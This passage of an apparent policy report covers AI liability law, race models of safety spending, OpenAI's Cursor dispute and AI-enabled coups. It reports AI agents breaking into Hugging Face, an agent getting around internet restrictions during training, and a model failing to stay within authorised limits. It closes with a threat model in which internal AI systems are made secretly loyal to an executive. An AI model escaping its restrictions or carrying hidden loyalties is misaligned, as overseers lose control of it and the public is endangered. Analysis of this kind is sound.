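Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification affects safety. A company that used a handful of examples to undo a model's refusals, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues did, would fall far below the compute threshold, and the original developer could fairly say that its model had been safe. The guidelines spare thousands of small companies from paperwork, but they also mean that after some dangerous changes, no provider is responsible for the modified model. If that model were used in a high-risk system, Article 25 could still make someone responsible for the system.

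Companies can be fined for breaking the AI Act, and the Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Product liability in Europe

Most of what an injured patient could claim now depends on the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. Damage can include medically recognised psychological harm.

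A component can be intangible, such as a model or a digital service. If a defective component makes a product defective, the patient can claim against the makers of both the product and the component, provided the product's maker authorised connecting the component to the product. The component's maker has a defence if the fault lay in the product's design or in the instructions the product's maker gave them.

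In the hospital case, the records company had built the transcription model into its system, so a patient could probably claim against both companies. A claim against the sepsis company would be harder because its predictor worked as designed on the records it received. But a court could decide that a safe predictor should cope with ordinary transcription errors.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others. This protects the patient if one company is insolvent, but it doesn't solve the incentive problem, because the companies may still split the loss in half.

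Contracts between companies can't reduce the patient's compensation, but they can change who finally pays it. For example, a product maker can agree not to recover any of the money from a small company that supplies a software component. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises businesses to review their indemnities and check that their contracts give them access to the information they would need to defend a claim.

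Only individuals can claim under the directive. The sepsis company couldn't use it to get compensation for its lost contracts. It would have to sue the transcription company under other law, and the two never had a contract. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that puts such a model into a product is liable for defects in the model.

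Under the directive, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form once a claim looks plausible. Judges can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. They also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of the AI Act could help a patient win compensation.

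Germany's new Product Liability Act treats integrated and separate suppliers differently. German courts can order disclosure from companies that aren't being sued, such as suppliers, but those companies can refuse in order to protect trade secrets, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The court presumes a defect if a defendant disobeys a disclosure order, but not if a company that isn't being sued refuses on those grounds.

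A patient who sued only the sepsis company might therefore never see the transcription company's test results. If one company made both models, it would have to hand over the results or face the presumption. Integration helps the patient here, although a patient who already suspected the transcription company could get the same advantage by suing it too.

The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 brought the start forward by a day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so both systems will operate for years. A software update that substantially modifies an older product can bring it under the new rules, but many routine updates probably won't.

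Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many were late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and five had made no known public progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany published its law in October. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a company under the directive itself, though national courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

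### Whether an American supplier answers for a chatbot

The best-known American test of a supplier's liability is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character.AI, the company's app, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had failed to protect him from an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot or to respond adequately when he talked about harming himself.

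Garcia also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked before starting the company. In 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI and rehired both founders, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. Google maintained that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had never helped design or manage its model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

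In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. American courts generally hold a component's maker responsible if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product and this made the product defective. Conway decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support such a claim.

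Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported in January that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms weren't public, and no jury ever decided Garcia's case. The May 2025 ruling may influence other judges, but it doesn't bind them.

Even a verdict against Google might have had little bearing on ordinary suppliers, because Garcia alleged unusually close ties, including that the technology had begun at Google. A developer that sells thousands of companies access to the same model has much less to do with each product. The question of a separate supplier's liability doesn't arise in lawsuits over ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the model and the app. When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after their son's suicide, for example, the company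 couldn't blame a separate model developer.

Supporters of holding suppliers liable argue that developers understand their models best and can fix a fault for every customer at once. Developers also tend to have more money than the companies they supply. Critics reply that a supplier can't monitor every product built on its model, and might respond to liability by refusing small customers or taking over the products itself. This objection is less convincing when the supplier is a developer that knew about a specific danger and could have corrected it cheaply, and more convincing when it is a cloud company that only rented out the chips.

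Character.AI's later bankruptcy shows why injured people look for a second company to sue. It filed for protection from its creditors on October 12, 2026, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. It still faced private lawsuits and government investigations. It plans to sell the app and business for $24.7 million in cash, and Disney is to pay $20 million for a technology licence and some other assets.

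The total is $44.7 million. Ten successful claims of $20 million each would come to $200 million, so the claimants would get about 22 cents on the dollar, even if they received all the proceeds and there were no other creditors. Insurance might add to that amount. Google, by contrast, could pay such claims in full.

A company that buys Character.AI's assets may not have to pay people with earlier claims against Character.AI. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asked to sell the assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. In such a sale, people with earlier claims usually have to seek payment from the proceeds, not from the buyer. The app and its models could therefore keep running under a company that isn't liable for harm they caused before the sale.

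The sales still needed a judge's approval in early December. State attorneys general opposed them, and on December 3 they asked the court to delay the sale hearing by seven days (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). They had also objected to the sale of users' data, including children's chat records. The buyer has agreed not to take the accounts or data of users under 18. The children's chat records could also be evidence in the remaining lawsuits, so the families need someone to preserve them, whoever owns the app.

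## How competition affects spending on safety

Liability gives a company a reason to spend money on safety, but fear of a faster rival can push it to spend less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that this fear often outweighs liability, because many AI companies see falling behind as a more immediate threat to their survival than paying for a rare catastrophe.

Researchers have mostly studied this pressure with mathematical models of a race. In these models, rivalry can make companies less careful, but results differ on whether the problem keeps getting worse as more rivals join. The models barely cover integration.

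### A race in which cutting corners helps a team win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later papers build on. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

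A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, teams can differ widely in capability, so skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins.

The model looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all *n* teams choose the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

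*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, teams choose complete safety. When *e* and *μ* both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care than weak ones, and the risk is

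1 − *μn* / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

If every team knows every capability, the result depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest safety level at which the second team gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. The risk is

1 − *μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1))

These two formulas hold for small *μ*, and Armstrong and colleagues give others for larger values. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when *e* = 1.

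| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but they can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *μ* = 10, for example, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

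Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams and *μ* = 2, both take full precautions when they lack this knowledge, but the risk rises to 42 percent when both know how their capabilities compare, because they may find that they are nearly equal.

### How later models change the conclusions

In the original model, the competitor with the slightest lead always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a small lead only improves a competitor's chances. In this version, competitors that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut more corners on safety. Sharing information about capabilities can therefore reduce the danger, unless even a small lead makes winning very likely.

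Secrecy can also prevent restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold. This threshold rises steadily and could represent progress in safety research. The firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not, and in between either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because one can build a lead before the other responds.

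*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, because its players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. One possible reason to race is that a catastrophe would affect a company even if it dropped out, so it may as well try to win, as the economist Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

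*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI would leave them worse off on average. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but it can also improve safety when there are few firms.

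One of that paper's authors had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about numbers. In Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least cautious player, and loosening restrictions makes a player's technology stronger. With *N* players, the temptation to loosen them is proportional to

(*N* − 1)*π* / (*N*(*N* + *π*))

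where *π* is the value of winning if the loss from a catastrophe is 1. At *π* = 0.1, the temptation is about a third lower with five players than with two. Each extra rival makes it less likely that a little more recklessness will decide the winner. But by this formula two players are the worst case only if *π* is below 1. If winning is worth more than a catastrophe would cost, a third player increases the temptation.

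Polborn's result also assumes that an extra player adds no danger unless it is the most reckless. If two labs each independently had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 4 percent. With five labs, it would be nearly 10 percent, and each would have to reduce its own risk to 0.8 percent to bring the total back to about 4 percent. The AI industry seems closer to this case, since several developers' models broke into outside systems during separate tests in 2026.

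Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively analyzes a race through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous stage.

| Labs | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
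|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

These figures aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition in the model so that a race between three labs would reproduce them. The model also gives each new lab its own computing capacity, so adding labs adds resources, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the labs.

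In Gan's model, a race can also undo part of the benefit of safety spending. If a rule made all three labs raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their compute, they would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. The labs would then have no compute left for customers, but the model ignores the revenue they would lose. Real labs need that revenue, so they probably couldn't raise capability research so much.

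*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played an AI race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the data did not show that players were safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60 percent, or that their general attitudes to risk predicted their choices.

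In a further analysis, not planned in advance, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were almost twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Falling behind also tended to make players less safe. But every race had two players, so the experiment can't show the effect of a third. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and outsiders.

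### What integration changes in a race

These models include the number of competitors and what each gains by winning, but not how many layers of the stack each controls. Companies that each own a complete stack can race as hard as companies that rent every layer. But integration can change a company's costs, its profits and what it stands to lose.

In the earlier example of a chip and an application, combining the two monopolists lowered the price and doubled sales. If the application had a dangerous fault, it would affect twice as many customers. The combined company earns a third more than the two separate companies did in total, so it has more money for testing. But it also loses a third more profit for each month of delay. Integration can therefore help a company afford a delay without giving it more reason to delay.

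Future profits can encourage caution if a catastrophe would destroy them. In Gan's model, each lab has an ordinary business that it keeps even if a rival wins the prize, but loses in a catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much arriving early helps a lab win, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's figures for three labs, the hurdle is 0.083. If each lab's ordinary business were three times as valuable, *π* would fall from one half to one quarter, and the hurdle would fall to 0.045. Google's advertising business might make it more cautious in this way. That caution would come from having more to lose rather than from controlling several layers, so an equally valuable shoe business would have the same effect.

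Cheaper computing power has a less predictable effect. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that divide compute between performance and safety. They don't study integration directly, but a developer that gets chips or cloud capacity at cost from its parent company has much the same advantage as one that receives a subsidy.

Suppose a developer quadruples its compute and keeps the same division. If performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, the odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

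4^(0.5 − 0.5*θ*)

where *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Starting from an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance rises to 85 percent if *θ* = 0.5 and falls to 74 percent if *θ* = 1.5.

In the same model, a small subsidy to one company can make a disaster more likely, while a very large one can make it extremely unlikely. Once its rivals can barely compete, the subsidised company can spend less on performance and more on safety. This works only if the company cares about avoiding disaster and extra compute improves safety. The large subsidy works by nearly ending the race, so a modest cost advantage from integration is unlikely to have the same effect. Google narrows any cost advantage it has over OpenAI and Anthropic when it sells them its chips or computing capacity.

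### Vehicle inspections, hospitals and banks

Other industries provide evidence from actual markets. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more local competitors passed a larger share of vehicles, and were more likely to lose a customer after failing that customer's car. Drivers want to pass, and other people breathe most of the pollution, so competition rewarded leniency. The study did not assign competitors at random, but the pattern of lost customers supports this explanation.

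Competition seems to have lowered death rates at English hospitals after a 2006 reform. The reform gave patients more choice of hospital, while the government fixed the prices hospitals received. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared how death rates changed after the reform in areas with more and less potential for competition. They fell more where patients had more alternatives, and hospitals there didn't spend more.

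Kessler and McClellan (2000), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, found a similar pattern among older American heart-attack patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme, which sets the prices it pays. In 1991, the share of patients who died within a year was 1.46 percentage points higher in the most concentrated quarter of hospital markets than in the least concentrated.

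But competition between hospitals doesn't always save lives. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, examined an earlier English reform, under which hospitals in the 1990s competed for contracts and could negotiate prices. Death rates after heart attacks were slightly higher where competition was stronger. Buyers could see waiting times but not death rates, which the government didn't publish until 1999, so hospitals apparently shortened waits at the expense of heart attack survival.

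Banks also resemble AI companies in that one bank's failure can harm people who never dealt with it. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, studied a rule from the nineteenth-century United States that required a new national bank to have $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people but $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. They compared towns near the threshold to separate the effect of easier entry from most other differences. Where entry was easier, banks lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail.

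Evidence across countries is less clear. *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Banking crises were less likely where a few banks held most of the market, but more likely where regulations restricted competition. So a concentrated market can still be competitive, and the number of banks may not show how much competitive pressure they face.

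| Market | Can buyers judge safety or quality? | Who bears the harm? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | They can see whether a car passes, and prefer leniency | Mostly outsiders | More lenient tests |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Patients | Fewer deaths |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | They could see waiting times but not death rates | Patients | Slightly more deaths |
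| American banks in the nineteenth century | With difficulty | Owners, depositors and the wider economy | More lending and more failures |

How competition affects the safety of AI products depends on the harm. A hospital that buys a transcription model can test its accuracy and has a reason to avoid errors that hurt its patients. Competition could therefore push suppliers to improve, as it did for hospitals after 2006. But if the model makes errors that buyers rarely notice, suppliers may compete on speed and price instead.

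Catastrophic misuse looks more like the emissions case. A customer usually loses nothing when a model helps a stranger attack another company, and may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Customers also can't easily check whether a developer would keep control of its most capable systems. Competition for customers therefore gives developers little reason to reduce these dangers unless a scandal, a court or a regulator makes them pay for the harm.

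Developers choose and pay for many of the outside evaluators that test their AI models, much as drivers in the emissions study choose inspection stations. A developer that wants to release a model quickly could prefer an evaluator that finds fewer problems, so more competition among evaluators might make tests more lenient. But a developer that wants to find faults before its customers do would prefer an evaluator that finds more.

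### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February, it made that pledge depend more openly on its rivals. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

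This closely resembles the behavior of the leading team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which takes more precautions as its lead over the second team grows. The change shows that a company may treat a close rival as a reason not to stop, but it doesn't prove that competition made Anthropic less careful in practice. A company can write down a condition that it would have applied anyway, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview two months after the change.

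OpenAI, by contrast, paused work several times while it had close rivals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that chief executive Sam Altman said the break-in had forced the pause.

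In September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

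These pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent delay. But they came after incidents or failed tests, so they are weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down to prevent a danger it had not yet seen. OpenAI's staff had let testing continue after a warning in June.

A reputation for safety can also help a company sell its products. Anthropic's published comparison of Claude's safeguards with GLM-5.3's, for example, also works as advertising. A business customer might pay for stronger safeguards if they also protect the business from embarrassing answers or stolen data, but has less reason to pay for research into keeping control of much more capable models. Safety as a selling point therefore favours precautions that directly benefit customers.

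Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international system that could slow development, citing "intense competitive pressure" on any company that slowed down alone.

Outside experts also worry about competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The estimate fell to 7 percent if practical and cost-effective countermeasures were taken. The survey's definition included races between countries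 as well as companies, and the question didn't cover whether having fewer companies, or more integrated ones, would be safer.

The companies' behaviour doesn't settle that question either. OpenAI continued a test in June and stopped training in July or August. Its main rivals and its degree of integration barely changed in between. New evidence of danger probably explains much of the difference, but publicity or the prospect of government action might too. With fewer rivals, OpenAI might have stopped in June, or it might have felt less pressure to respond.

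Comparing companies has a similar problem. Google is much more integrated than Anthropic, but it also has different managers, products, finances and obligations to investors, and any of these could explain a difference in safety spending. Companies also don't publish spending figures that outsiders can readily compare. A convincing test would need something that changed a company's competitive position for reasons unrelated to safety, as the 6,000-person threshold did for banks, and records of what the company spent on safety before and after.

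## The power a company gains by controlling several layers

AI companies often buy from their own rivals. A developer that sells its model to other businesses and also runs an application can decide which models its competitors get and when.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor is a popular code editor whose users choose among models from several developers. OpenAI had supplied models to Cursor for nearly four years while selling its own coding tool, Codex. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX was already training a model with Cursor and wanted a coding agent to compete with Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and others. The purchase closed on August 14, giving SpaceX a leading application in addition to its data centres and Grok models.

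Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and wouldn't provide future models, such as Astra, in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service. After Musk bought Twitter, it had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also had only a limited time to cancel the contract after Cursor changed owners, so it couldn't wait long to see how SpaceX behaved.

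Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. Musk wrote that he couldn't care less. Users who wanted OpenAI's models could have kept using them by connecting their own OpenAI accounts or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

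OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its models. It extended the deadline when that day came, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement gives stronger protection against misuse of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

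*Foreclosure* means using control of an input or a sales channel to shut out rivals that need it. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) came close to calling the withdrawal foreclosure in September, arguing that the decision made access to models a competitive tool and strengthened Codex.

Suppose a developer earns $4 a month from each person who uses its model in a rival's editor, and would earn $12 if that person subscribed to its own editor. If it cuts off the rival, it loses $4 per user and gains $12 for each one who switches, so it profits if more than a third switch. A developer without an editor has no such incentive, because it earns nothing when people switch editors. In Cursor's case, most users already relied on other developers' models and probably had little reason to leave.

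It's hard to tell which motive mattered more to OpenAI, because letting Cursor's users connect their own accounts was an odd concession in either case. If OpenAI feared that SpaceX would copy its models' answers, the answers would presumably still have passed through SpaceX's software, and the concession also makes little sense as a way to weaken a competitor. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI changed its mind because it wants more revenue before its stock-market listing, and that SpaceX hopes to rent data centres to OpenAI. Neither company has confirmed this.

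A supplier can also weaken a customer by holding back its newest product. OpenAI's older models stayed in Cursor throughout the dispute, but Cursor apparently went without Astra for about three months after its release. This gap would matter much more if Astra had no close substitute.

SpaceX also sells computing capacity to its rivals. The developer Reflection pays it $150 million a month under a deal that runs through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), and Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX could seriously damage Anthropic by cutting it off, but it would lose about $15 billion a year in revenue.

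Open-weight models offer some protection from such disputes because the supplier cannot withdraw them. Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But Cursor has since told two US House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Political pressure can therefore still deprive a company of this alternative.

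### Favouritism, copying and lock-in

An integrated company can disadvantage a rival application while continuing to supply it. It can give its own application new models first, charge it less, or make it the default on devices the company sells. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, list such favouritism among the harms they expect from an unregulated AI oligopoly, along with copying, lock-in and anticompetitive acquisitions.

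A supplier can copy its customers' products more easily because it can see how their businesses are doing. Suppose a start-up sells a tool that checks building plans, and its requests to a developer's model grow from 100,000 to two million a month. The developer can see from the bills alone that demand is strong. If it can also read the requests, it learns what builders want to know and can launch a similar tool. A contract can forbid the developer to read the requests or train on them, but the developer still has to count them to bill the start-up.

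Lock-in grows as a customer adapts to a supplier. Marciniak notes that a customer may fit its data, security procedures and staff training to one company's products, and would have to redo much of that work to switch suppliers. He argues that the company's private decisions can then work like public rules. For instance, its terms of service can determine what research a university may do with a model.

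Marciniak thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. The second condition doesn't hold for Cursor, which could replace OpenAI fairly easily. All four might hold for a hospital that keeps its records, email and diagnostic models with one company. They might also hold for a customer of a company that controls a single layer but has no rivals there.

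### Turning profits into political influence

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Luigi Zingales (2017) describes a cycle in which companies use money to gain political power and use that power to make more money. He calls it the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. An AI company could, for example, lobby for a safety rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

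Any very profitable company can lobby lawmakers, whether it controls one layer or five. But when separate companies supply the layers, their interests often conflict. A chipmaker wants to sell to as many developers as possible, while a leading developer may want its rivals to get fewer chips, so lawmakers hear both arguments. A company that owns both businesses can settle the disagreement privately and lobby for whatever suits the whole company.

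Some companies can also influence what voters read. SpaceX owns both an AI business and the social network X, and Narechania and Sitaraman worry that concentration will give a few companies outsized influence over information. Neither point shows that integrated companies get more favourable laws than specialised companies of the same size. Comparing the two would be difficult because the richest companies are often integrated.

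### Keeping the strongest models inside

A developer that depends on selling access to its models has to release good ones. An integrated company can profit from a model it never sells, by using it to design chips, write software or improve its other products. Integration therefore weakens a commercial reason to release new capabilities.

Developers already use models internally before releasing them to the public. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developed between January and March 2024 and released in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 but hadn't released it by April 2025. Developers need some of this time to test their models, so a delay doesn't prove that they are keeping capabilities for themselves.

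But a delay of a few months could matter much more if AI automates AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates in the first four months after full automation. In that case, a developer that released its models four months late would be using systems about three years ahead of the public's. Davidson and colleagues add that, when they wrote, no rule required companies to publish what their internal models could do.

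### Whether models tend towards monopoly

These powers are greatest when customers have few alternatives. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the market for *foundation models*, large models that support many applications, may become more concentrated. They say that developers compete fiercely today, but that the market also has large economies of scale and scope.

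Economies of scale arise because a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Suppose a model costs $2 billion a year to develop and $40 a year to run for each subscriber. A company with 100 million subscribers has an average cost of $20 + $40 = $60 per subscriber. For a company with 20 million, it's $100 + $40 = $140. The larger company can charge $70 and make a profit, while the smaller one would lose $70 on each subscriber at that price.

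Economies of scope arise when one model improves several products, such as a search engine, a code editor and a phone. An integrated company can divide the development cost among them. A specialised developer can get some of the same benefit by selling its model to many application companies.

Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that each year the cost of developing a frontier model grows 2.5-fold, while the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third. After two years, a new frontier model costs 6.25 times as much as the old one, but matching the old one takes only a ninth of the compute. If the price of compute stays the same, a company that stays two years behind the leader spends about a fifty-sixth as much. The rising cost of frontier models can therefore reduce the number of companies at the frontier without reducing the number just behind it.

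So far no single company has come to dominate the market for models. The largest developer had 19 percent of use on OpenRouter, according to Akimitsu's figures. OpenAI's small share of Cursor's traffic also suggests programmers have real alternatives. The technical lead has also moved between companies. By April 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record on Epoch AI's broader index.

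This is evidence against a monopoly today, but Korinek and Vipra's argument is about where the market is heading. Several developers may be able to stay at the frontier only as long as investors pay for their computing capacity. If investors stopped, the developers with other profitable businesses would probably last longest, and the industry would become both more concentrated and more integrated.

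### How a small group might seize a state

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this check, allowing a small group, or even one person, to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They think executives of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try.

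Their argument assumes AI much more capable than today's. It has to surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, for no more computation than a human brain uses. By one estimate they cite, the largest AI company could have about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the company could run

10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million to 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion copies.

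One danger is that a leader openly replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader. For example, a president could demand that military robots follow presidential orders, and in a crisis the army might deploy them without settling what they should do if an order is illegal. Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, so the leader might not need the whole army.

Another danger is that AI systems could be secretly loyal to a company executive. The executive could tell the company's internal AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. If the government then bought those systems for the army, the executive could take command of them.

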